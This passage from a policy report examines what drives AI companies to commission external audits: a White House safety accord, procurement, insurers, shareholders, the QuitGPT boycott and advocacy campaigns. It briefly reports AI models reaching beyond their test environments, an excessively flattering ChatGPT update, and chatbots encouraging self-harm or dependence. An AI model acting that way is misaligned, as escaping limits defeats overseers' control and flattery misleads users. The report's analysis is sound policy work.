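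The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law, but it creates no regulatory requirements and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch and argues that it makes industry self-regulation the government's answer to a series of AI safety failures. Several of these failures involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that had reached beyond their test environments.

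Participants disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. New York's experience supports this view, since many employers there appear to have published nothing even though the law provides for fines. But six famous companies are much easier to watch than thousands of employers, and each would face awkward questions if it alone had no auditor. A company that broke a public promise might also face a claim that it misled customers.

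### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan report the following timetable:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
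- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But as Stan points out, no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire an auditor by the December deadline and still have no findings a year later.

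The order of the dates is also awkward because each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor may therefore agree on a scope and a fee before anyone has written down what the controls must achieve. If the company then writes those standards alone, it will be audited against its own rules. An auditor could reduce this problem by insisting that its contract include some outside criteria, but it would be negotiating with the company paying it.

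### Who counts as an auditor

The accord requires the external auditor to be independent but doesn't define "independent". Desai, Schellman's chief executive, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. One might give a non-profit several months of access to its models, while the other might pay a consultancy to spend three weeks reading its policies.

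Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships before work begins, published methods and independent checks on quality. Testing a model and examining a company's controls take different skills, and Desai argues that expertise in one doesn't fully qualify someone for the other. This suggests that auditing a frontier developer may require a team with both. An accounting firm might confirm that every required test was signed off without noticing that the tests were too easy, while a machine-learning researcher might recognize the weak tests but overlook a missing sign-off.

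Another auditor, Patrick Sullivan of the firm A-LIGN, calls for similar rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argues that a credible market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and A-LIGN also audits technology companies, so rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring both critics work. Such rules could also exclude non-profits that have more experience of testing frontier models. The critics' diagnosis still seems right, but the accord lets the developer choose its auditor, and the Gujarat experiment supports giving that choice to someone else, which is a stronger remedy than either qualifications or disclosure.

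### Safety first, fairness elsewhere

The risks named in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that act outside their limits. An auditor could confirm that all four layers were working without checking whether a model treats men and women differently or what happens to users' conversations. The Illinois law and the federal draft also focus on catastrophic risk.

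The company that sells hiring software would fall outside all three, even if it built its product on a signatory's model. Illinois was the first of these states to order audits of frontier developers, but those audits won't show whether the software that ranked a warehouse applicant in Chicago is fair. A separate Illinois law prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in hiring but doesn't require an audit. New York City does require one, though an applicant there may have trouble finding the result.

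## Business customers, insurers and shareholders

Even if no law requires a company to hire an auditor, it may still have to satisfy its business customers, insurers and shareholders. Customers have the most direct influence because they can refuse to sign a contract.

### Why a corporate buyer can insist

Suppose an employer pays the hiring-software company $240,000 a year. A chatbot company would have to lose a thousand subscribers paying $20 a month to lose the same revenue, and those subscribers would have to find one another and agree on what they wanted. The employer can make its demand in a single email before it signs, when the seller most wants the deal.

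Purchasing staff at large organisations send suppliers a questionnaire about security, privacy and now often AI, and can drop a supplier whose answers don't satisfy them. An employer buying hiring software has its own reason to ask about it, since a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim against the employer even if another company wrote the software.

Buyers can use contracts to keep this power after the sale. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, recommends clauses that let the buyer audit a supplier's AI, demand particular evidence and require corrections. It also recommends that suppliers impose equally strict terms on their own suppliers. That may be unrealistic for a small company that rents its language model from a frontier developer, because losing such a small customer would barely affect the developer.

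### From questionnaire to certificate

Imagine a supermarket chain that wants software to rank 60,000 job applicants a year. In a questionnaire, it asks the software supplier whether it has a SOC 2 report, which covers security and similar controls, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages its AI. The supplier has the report but leaves the question about the certificate blank.

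Tarry Singh's *The Certificate You Did Not List* describes deals that stall because suppliers fail the first screening, before anyone discusses the price. Singh gives the example of Anthropic, which announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. A competitor without the certificate now has to explain why when it bids for one of Anthropic's customers.

The supermarket chain likes the software, so it offers a one-year contract on condition that the company obtains the certificate within nine months. The company completes the certification process described earlier and sends the certificate in the eighth month, and the chain renews the contract.

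A careful purchasing manager would first check what the certificate covers. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, advises executives to ask who the assessor is, what expertise the assessor has, and what the assessment covered and omitted. Here the manager would discover that nobody had measured the software's impact ratio. The chain used its bargaining power to get a management certificate, but it had enough to get a bias test. It could have asked for one in the same questionnaire, and demanded a new test after every major update and the right to end the contract if the ratio fell below 0.80.

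### How often buyers ask

There is little independent evidence on whether suppliers lose business without a certificate. Most claims that they do come from firms that sell certification or help companies prepare for it, and these firms benefit if suppliers believe the claims.

According to Singh, a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner found that 83% of Fortune 500 procurement teams planned to require "alignment" with ISO/IEC 42001 from technology suppliers by 2027. As Singh points out, alignment doesn't always mean a certificate, and a supplier may be able to satisfy the buyer with its own documents. These are also only plans, and a purchasing team may drop the requirement if its managers want a product from a supplier that can't meet it.

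Two firms that audit companies against such standards report growing demand. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, write that interest in certification surged over the previous year. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* reports that potential customers are asking sales teams more questions about AI. It predicts that the certificate will become a basic requirement within two years, which implies that many buyers do not yet require it.

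A-LIGN and Singh expected the EU's AI Act to add to this pressure in 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for hiring software to December 2027, so some buyers may feel less urgency.

According to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, requests for evidence are most common where AI affects jobs, health, education, finance or public services. Bright Defense also works in compliance, but the pattern is plausible because mistakes in these fields can lead to expensive claims.

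Official figures measure the supply of audits better than the demand for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued Britain's AI assurance industry at about £1.01 billion in 2024, and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. These totals include firms that sell software tools or check their own systems, so they don't show how many customers insisted on an outside audit.

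### What insurers exclude

Insurers can also push companies towards audits by refusing to cover those that haven't had one, or by charging them more. So far, though, insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover.

Older liability policies often didn't mention AI, so they might pay for losses it caused. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation (Carrier Management, 2026). The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

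Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition of generative AI, which includes any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". This clearly covers a companion chatbot, but it might not cover software that only gives each applicant a score.

The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of insurance, including errors and omissions insurance, which typically pays when a customer claims a product or service was faulty. The exclusion reportedly applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to the insured company's AI policies and procedures.

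An exclusion like this gives a company some reason to make its product safer, because the company must pay for any harm itself. But it gives little reason to hire an outside auditor, since even a perfect report wouldn't restore the cover. To encourage audits, an insurer has to offer something in return, as AIUC does by insuring AI agents that have passed its AIUC-1 tests. These tests are mainly about security, safety and reliability. According to the law firm Fenwick, some insurers now cover AI explicitly, but exclusions are more common.

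It is not yet clear how widely insurers have adopted the new exclusions. In a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished in July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, said he didn't know how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said in the same article that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption, but said customers might avoid insurers with broad exclusions and some insurers might prefer to charge extra for the risk. The broker Gallagher has seen the exclusions start to appear in policies, according to Insurance News.

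AI lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study based on data from Testudo, a company that itself insures AI risks. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. An insurer that studied these figures might ask who owns the training data before asking whether the software treats women fairly.

### When the buyer's interests differ from other people's

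Business customers ask about the risks that could cost them money, which may differ from the risks to the people the software affects. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool will want to know whether it could leak patients' records. The hospital may be less concerned about whether the tool misses slightly more illness in patients with dark skin, because no single patient could see the pattern and sue. A school buying a tutoring chatbot may check that it keeps pupils' data safe but not whether lonely children become dependent on it.

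Buyers and outsiders have overlapping interests where the law makes harm to outsiders expensive for the buyer. An employer that expects discrimination claims has good reason to ask for an impact ratio, but it may prefer not to know, because a rejected applicant could use a bad result in court. In the United States, employers may have less reason to ask in future, because the federal government is moving away from treating unequal effects as discrimination. Employers that stop worrying about such claims could easily drop the question from their purchasing forms.

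### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders can ask for information that customers never request. In the United States, an investor who meets certain conditions can have a proposal printed in the company's voting papers for shareholders to vote on. Most of these proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if a majority votes for them.

Some investors ask the company to publish a report, which its own staff could write, while others ask for an assessment by an outsider. The table gives examples of both, with recorded votes. The Amazon figure comes from ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors, and the Microsoft figures come from the news site GeekWire. The others come from the investor network PRI, including its *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* and *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*.

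| Company and year | Subject | Did it ask for an outside assessor? | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | How AI-driven advertising affects human rights | Yes | 14.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | What more the company could do about false information | Yes | 9.3% |
| Amazon, 2025 | How well the board oversees AI's risks to human rights | Yes | 11.8%, leaving out founders' shares |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Whether its checks stop customers misusing its AI and cloud services | No | Over 26% |
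| Microsoft, 2025 | How it uses customers' data to train and run AI | No | Over 13% |
| Palantir, 2026 | How its products affect human rights | No | 12.5% |

Even the proposals at Alphabet and Amazon would have produced only second-party audits, since the company would choose and pay the assessor.

*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 shareholder proposals about AI at American companies in 2026, up from 12 in 2024. None had won a majority by June, and median support was about 10%. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Shareholders of the Canadian company Shopify also rejected a proposal on responsible AI, which its board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote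 down responsible AI proposal*, 2026).

Vote totals understate support among other shareholders at companies where founders hold shares with extra votes. Alphabet's founders control 52.9% of its votes. If they all voted against the 2026 proposal on false information, at least a fifth of the other votes cast were in favour.

Even so, most other investors didn't support it. Some large funds will back a request for information but not one that tells the company how to do its work. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, says it won't support proposals that prescribe detailed methods, and a demand for a particular kind of audit may count as one. In the table, Microsoft's two reports attracted more support on average than the outside assessments, but this could also be because Microsoft has no founder with a controlling vote and had just faced a scandal.

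Some shareholder proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals of all kinds, and the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to only five of the exclusions. For the 2026 season, the staff stopped reviewing most requests to exclude proposals. Amazon then tried to exclude seven, and Glass Lewis found that none went to a vote.

### What Microsoft and Palantir did next

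The proposal on Microsoft's checks followed reports that the Israeli military was using the company's services in the war in Gaza. In May 2025 Microsoft said that an internal and an external review had found no evidence of misuse, though it admitted it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own computers. In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance.

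Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the firm examined Microsoft's business records but not the customer's files, because Microsoft wanted to protect the customer's privacy. The review found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. In September Microsoft cut off some of the services involved.

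Shareholders voted in December, after the investigation and the decision to cut off those services, so the vote can't have caused either. Microsoft acknowledges that shareholders, employees and the public had raised concerns earlier, but it opened the second review in response to the newspaper's findings.

In June 2026 Microsoft published its summary and listed five areas for improvement, including its checks before signing national security contracts and its guidance to employees on acceptable uses of its products. The summary came after the vote, but Microsoft attributes the improvements to Covington's suggestions and its own ideas. It had already announced one of them, a new channel for employees to report concerns, in autumn 2025. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) objects that the summary doesn't explain the investigation's methods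 or set deadlines for the improvements. The investors have filed their proposal again for the meeting on 8 December 2026, now backed by holders of more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million.

The new proposal (IPJC, 2026) describes alleged harm to Palestinians and to immigrants in the United States, then cites the risk of lawsuits, boycotts and damage to Microsoft's reputation. Fellow shareholders may care about the people harmed, but a proposal has a better chance if it also gives them a financial reason to vote for it.

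A proposal for a human rights assessment at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, got only 12.5% of all votes, although Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026) calculates that 56% of votes from outside the company's leadership favoured it. If nobody in the leadership supported the proposal, shareholders outside it cast only about 22% of all votes. Palantir has refused to carry out the assessment, arguing that its confidentiality agreements forbid it. Those agreements might justify leaving customers' secrets out of the published version, but they are a weaker reason for not examining the effects on human rights at all.

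Investors also write to boards. The NYC Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (February 2026) asked independent directors to commission an outside assessment of the company's work for US immigration authorities. The proposal that went to a vote in June, by contrast, would have let Palantir assess itself.

Shareholders may soon lose their federal right to put proposals to a vote, because the SEC (2026) proposed in September to abolish the rule that grants it and leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. The same package would end the type of notice through which Investor Advocates for Social Justice published its case against Microsoft. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway (2026).

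## Whether consumers make companies accept audits

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has far less bargaining power than a corporate buyer. But popular services have millions of such customers, who together could have more influence than any single buyer.

### From a complaint to an audit

Suppose a newspaper reports that a companion chatbot has encouraged some users to harm themselves. Consumer pressure will lead to an audit only if all of the following happen:

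1. Subscribers learn of the problem.
2. They care about it enough to act.
3. They have an alternative that they find acceptable.
4. They leave in numbers large enough for the company to notice, and it understands why.
5. The company decides that an audit is a better answer than an apology, a new feature or silence.

Many faults go unnoticed because each user sees only their own conversations. If a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men, the advice may look reasonable to each woman who receives it. People who learn of a fault may care less about harm to strangers than about losing a product they like. Finding an alternative is hardest for someone attached to a companion chatbot, since a rival won't have the same personality or remember their conversations. A company that sees cancellations rise may also blame its prices or a competitor's new model.

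Borrowers, like job applicants, are usually not the customers for the AI that scores them. They can try another lender, but that lender may use the same software.

### The price of an audit in subscribers

A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. The lowest estimate for a level 2 audit of a frontier developer is $1 million. The company would recover that cost if the audit persuaded about 4,170 people who would otherwise have left to stay for a year. If the company spends $8 a month on computing for each subscriber, it would need to keep about 6,940.

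Using the simpler figure of 4,170, the burden depends mainly on the size of the service.

| Paying subscribers | Share the audit must keep for a year |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 21% |
| 200,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 0.42% |
| 50 million | 0.008%, or one in 12,000 |

The service in the last row is roughly the size of ChatGPT in March 2026, according to the commentator Alberto in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* The cost of an audit would be negligible for a service that large, but a start-up with 20,000 subscribers would need the audit to keep a fifth of them from cancelling just to cover its cost.

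Now suppose the companion chatbot has a million subscribers. The newspaper story reaches 300,000 of them and troubles 120,000. Of those, half know of an alternative they would accept, and one in ten of that half cancel. The company loses 6,000 subscribers and $1.44 million a year in revenue. An audit would have to win back or retain nearly 70% of them to cover its cost. If a new safety filter costs $200,000 and would keep as many subscribers, the company will probably build the filter and skip the audit.

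These calculations leave out some possible benefits of an audit, such as attracting new subscribers or finding a fault that would have led to an expensive lawsuit. But the company would be guessing, because it probably doesn't know whether an audit keeps any subscribers.

A company could run an experiment to test whether audit findings persuade subscribers to stay. When subscribers click "cancel", a randomly chosen half would see a summary of the auditor's findings and the other half would see the usual page. If 30% of subscribers normally cancel in a year, the company would need about 190,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.42 percentage points in that rate. Only a big service could run that test. A smaller one could detect only a much larger effect, but it would also need a larger effect to recover the cost of the audit.

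### What auditors say moves their clients

Schiff and colleagues directly studied why companies ask for audits. Between April and August 2022 they invited 100 people who worked on AI ethics audits and interviewed 34 of them, in seven countries. The interviewees worked at 23 organisations, including nine in the United States and six in Spain. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and interviewees at the other five audited their own employer's systems.

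Most interviewees named regulation as a motive, and reputation came second. Of 324 remarks about motives, 104 mentioned regulation and 69 reputation. The interviewees agreed less about whether growing public concern, or awareness among investors and boards, played a major part. Several credited one or two senior managers who believed in the work.

Much of this regulation did not yet exist. The law mentioned most often, the EU's AI Act, was adopted only in 2024, so companies were preparing for rules that might still change. But one American auditor expected that companies "will not feel the heat for several years," because Europe's data protection law had led to little effort even years after it passed.

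One could read the second motive, reputation, as indirect consumer pressure. A company that worries about its name presumably worries about losing customers, even if none have left yet. Some of the interviews support this reading. Interviewees connected reputation with customers' trust, and a Spanish auditor described clients who saw ethics partly as "a branding issue." An American auditor said the starting point had been public outrage over a risk that somebody had uncovered.

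People other than consumers can also damage a company's reputation. An auditor in Singapore described clients who feared trouble with "either the media or the regulators", and others mentioned employees' trust. The "customers" may also be businesses, since the auditors' clients included insurers, banks and telecommunications firms, some of which sell to other companies.

The auditors' reports are better evidence than their remarks. A company that commissions an audit to reassure consumers has to tell them about it, but Schiff and colleagues found that auditors wrote almost all their final reports for readers inside the company. Public versions were mostly hypothetical. The auditors also seldom consulted members of the public or vulnerable groups. This suggests that consumers were a minor concern for most of these clients. Managers may still have wanted a private warning of anything that might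 later upset customers, which an internal report could provide.

The study has two larger weaknesses as evidence about consumers. The interviewees were auditors, so their account of clients' motives is second-hand, and firms that sell audits have a commercial reason to emphasise laws that would require them. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few people paid for an AI product of their own, so auditors had probably seen little consumer pressure. Regulation may well still rank above reputation, since many audits now result from laws, but the finding on public concern needs checking again.

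### What users have won by complaining

Since then, ChatGPT's users have twice made OpenAI change its product quickly. The first time, in 2025, an update had made the chatbot excessively flattering. Many users complained that it had become unusable, and OpenAI reversed the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

The second came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew the older GPT-4o. Users objected under the slogan "Keep4o", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and had built their work around it. They found GPT-5 less creative and reliable, and complained that they had received no warning.

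These complaints easily passed the first four steps. Users noticed the fault themselves, it affected them personally, and OpenAI could see exactly what they disliked. But at the fifth step an audit would not have helped, because OpenAI could restore what it had taken away without one.

Some users did raise concerns that an external audit might address. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the Keep4o campaign by theme. The most common theme (15.3% of posts) was how the company had handled the dispute, including whether it had answered feedback and been open enough. A company can respond to such complaints with an audit, but a clearer announcement and a longer notice period are much cheaper.

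Consumer pressure can also conflict with an auditor's criteria. In October 2025 Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and said the company had made the product "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. An auditor checking whether a chatbot encourages dependence might have wanted more of those restrictions. A subscriber who enjoys a warm, flattering companion can't easily tell that it is harming them, and may cancel if the company fixes it.

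### What QuitGPT asked for

The QuitGPT campaign of 2026 is a better test of ethical pressure, because its supporters objected to OpenAI's conduct, not the quality of its product. It began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political group. In February its organisers said they would continue until OpenAI's leaders pledged to stop funding Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's political groups, according to fnnews (2026).

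The campaign grew much faster after 27 February, when Altman announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had just collapsed because the company wanted the contract to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting what Anthropic had refused. It urged people to switch to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or privacy-focused services such as Lumo, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026).

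*Raving Against the Machine* is an interview with the organisers of a boycott of OpenAI, published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers in technology companies. The organisers demand that OpenAI's executives stop their political donations and that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They will end the boycott only when OpenAI has met both demands and somebody has "verified" this. They don't say who would verify it, and neither demand mentions an audit.

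### How many people left

The organisers told Psst.org that four and a half million people had joined through social media and the petition. That figure counts supporters, many of whom gave up nothing to join. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* had noticed earlier that the campaign's counter seemed to include anyone who ticked any of several boxes on its website, though only one box meant "I cancelled my subscription".

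The organisers estimate just over 200,000 cancellations, or about one for every 22 people who joined. Psst.org did not verify either figure, although in its introduction to the interview it credits the campaign with persuading over four million people to cancel. The organisers also claim to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, which is hard to check because the company's shares were not publicly traded.

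App data is a more independent measure. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) used estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the days around the announcement.

| Measure in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| People uninstalling ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 295% on the day before |
| Average daily uninstalls, 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
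| Downloads of ChatGPT, 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 775% on the day before |
| Daily users of the ChatGPT app | Down 2% on the previous week |
| Visits to ChatGPT's website, 1 March | Down 17% on the previous week |
| Downloads of Claude, 28 February | Up 51% on the day before |

The organisers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure of 295%. Neither percentage shows how many people left. If 10,000 people uninstall an app on a normal day, a 295% rise means about 30,000 more do so. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. The number of daily users is more informative, and it barely changed over the week, although website visits fell more.

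Even the users who did leave may not have been much of a loss to OpenAI. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing researcher quoted in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), says the controversy drew so much attention to AI assistants that OpenAI's active user count was "basically flat" just after it, while Anthropic's rose sharply. New users had apparently replaced many of those who left.

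The boycott's effect is also hard to separate from ChatGPT's longer decline. Alberto notes that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which uses a different measure, found that ChatGPT's share of daily users fell to 38.7% in March, the fourth monthly decline in a row. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% that month. Claude's share of daily users, however, jumped from about 4% to 10%, too suddenly to be part of the old trend.

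Some of Claude's gains lasted. It still had 10.3% of the market in May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*. But its share of the visitors that chatbots send to other websites fell from 2.91% in March to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026).

People switched because one company had refused a contract and another had signed one, which was easy to understand. Switching was also easy because the rival was free to try and had recently added a way to import a user's stored information from another chatbot. An audit report is harder to understand and does not make switching easier. If consumers mainly reward visible gestures, companies have more reason to make them than to pay for a careful audit that few subscribers will read.

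### What OpenAI offered in return

Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On 2 March OpenAI published extra contract language that bars anyone from intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying their personal data. The boycott deserves some of the credit, but so do the journalists, former officials and employees who criticised the deal in the same few days. When the boycott's organisers spoke to Psst.org, the donations had not stopped to their satisfaction.

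None of this involved an outside auditor. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company relies on its own software to detect forbidden uses and its own security-cleared staff to monitor the work, which will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. "Independently" here means that OpenAI doesn't have to take the Pentagon's word for it. In auditing terms, this is a first-party check by a company with a valuable contract to protect.

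The public could not check the contract either, because OpenAI released only extracts. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security, told one critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language." In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), the former Justice Department lawyer Alan Rozenshtein argues that only releasing the contract could settle what it says. Other critics quoted there worry that the word "intentionally" in the extracts could leave room for surveillance that the government describes as incidental.

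An auditor with a security clearance could have read the full contract and reported whether OpenAI's public statements matched it, without publishing anything secret. With more access, the auditor could have tested the detection software and examined a sample of the requests it blocked or let through. OpenAI could not have accepted such an audit without the Pentagon's agreement. The demand about donations did not require an auditor, since many donations appear in public records.

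Cost would not have prevented an audit. If the 200,000 cancellations were real and each person paid $20 a month, OpenAI was losing $48 million a year. A $1 million audit would have paid for itself by keeping one in 48 of those subscribers for a year. But many of them had left over donations to Trump, which the audit would not have addressed, and others opposed any military work. OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that an auditor's report would bring them back, and changing the contract was faster.

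OpenAI later promised to hire an external auditor under the White House accord, but this is poor evidence that QuitGPT indirectly obtained an audit. The promise came seven months after the boycott surged and does not cover political donations or surveillance.

### Could a boycott demand an audit?

The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted QuitGPT early on, argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. Alberto quotes his two examples, the campaigns against Nestlé from 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, which each had a clear target and plenty of alternatives for shoppers. On this view the chatbot market suits a boycott, since one in five users now has more than one chatbot app installed, compared with one in 20 at the end of 2023.

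Alberto is more sceptical, and estimates what a much bigger boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left and 5% of them were paying, the company would lose 500,000 subscriptions, or about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is roughly 0.4% of the $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. The commenter on the forum post points out that losing the other 9.5 million, who use the service for free, might save the company money on computing. That saving matters less now that OpenAI shows advertisements, because free users bring in some revenue too.

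Alberto also cites an experiment published in 2018 by Damon Centola and colleagues. The researchers let groups of about 20 people settle on a shared convention, then planted a minority who pushed for a different one. The groups kept their convention when the minority was smaller than a quarter of the group, but the whole group switched when it reached a quarter. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 225 million people, far more than any boycott has claimed.

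This comparison probably sets the threshold too high. The participants needed to coordinate with one another, while someone can use Claude even if all their friends use ChatGPT. The comparison is also about when a product collapses, and a company may make a concession long before that, as OpenAI did within days when its app had lost perhaps 2% of its daily users in one country.

So a boycott of this size can win a concession, but the company will tend to choose the smallest one that quietens its critics. Campaigners who want an audit would have to make it their demand. QuitGPT could have asked OpenAI to let a named auditor compare the whole contract with its public promises by a certain date, and to publish the conclusion. That would have given the company a definite way to end at least part of the dispute. But it is harder to recruit people with such a demand. QuitGPT's first Instagram post,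 about a political donation, reached 20 million views, and a post about contract verification would probably have reached far fewer.

Broader boycotts are less likely to produce audits. In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus called for one in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), arguing that the leading companies are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent and have no serious plan for the risks. Someone who accepts this argument can't switch to a rival chatbot and has to give up a tool they may use every day. No single company can win them back by having its own product audited.

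Consumers may have more influence if they act through an organisation that buys in bulk. The QuitGPT organisers describe a supporter at the University of Edinburgh who gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. The university could also make an audit a condition of renewing the contract.

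## How advocacy groups get companies audited

Unlike scattered customers, an advocacy group can pay people to test a product, pursue a complaint for years and negotiate over who the auditor will be. It can also act for people who never bought the product, such as applicants rejected by hiring software.

### The usual order of a campaign

Many campaigns start with a test. For example, a children's charity might open accounts on a companion chatbot, giving the user's age as 13, and find that the chatbot begins a romantic role-play in 30 of 100 conversations. If the charity set its criteria beforehand, the test is already a small third-party audit.

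The charity then publishes the result, perhaps as a rating. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents about technology, publishes risk ratings of AI products, and in 2025 it judged companion chatbots unsafe for anyone under 18. A parent can act on a rating without reading a report, and the company can't edit the rating. But a parent can't tell from a single grade whether the problem is leaked data or dangerous advice, and the grade may be out of date after the product's next update.

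A complaint to a regulator can go further, because the regulator can demand documents that the charity would never see. But the regulator may not respond. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which receives many of these complaints, had fewer staff in 2023 than in 1979, according to *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2023), a US consumer group's submission to a government inquiry.

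If a regulator is slow, an advocacy group can sue the company or negotiate with it. A lawsuit may reveal internal records, but it is expensive and the settlement may be secret. Negotiation is cheaper, but the company will want something in return, such as an end to public criticism.

Campaigners often demand an outside auditor because they and the company don't trust each other's figures. If a charity found role-play in 30 of 100 conversations and the company says its own tests found it in one, an auditor could find out why the results differ. The charity then has to check whether anything changes, for example by rerunning the same script six months later.

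### Four campaigns compared

Few campaigns go through every step. The table compares three that led to an audit and one that led to a law requiring audits.

| | Facebook | HireVue | Upstart | Children's chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Hate speech, voter suppression and discriminatory advertising | Facial analysis of job applicants | Loan prices that varied with the applicant's college | Teenagers' suicides linked to chatbots |
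| Who pressed | Civil rights groups | A privacy group | A student borrowers' group | Child-safety groups and bereaved parents |
| Who chose the auditor | The company | The company | The company and its critics | Each company will |
| What the auditor examined | Policies and how staff applied them | One type of assessment | The lending model | Compliance with a new law, from 2029 at the latest |
| What the public could read | The reports | A report behind a non-disclosure agreement | The reports | A summary, once there are audits |
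| What changed | A new civil rights team | The end of facial analysis | Some changes, but not the main one the critics wanted | Product rules from July 2027 |
| Other pressures | Lawsuits, then an advertisers' boycott | A state law on video interviews | Questions from US senators | Lawsuits and a threatened ballot measure |

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook, now Meta, agreed to a civil rights audit in 2018 after years of complaints from civil rights groups. It hired Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead the work. Algorithms were only one part of the audit, which also covered the company's rules on elections, hate speech and advertising.

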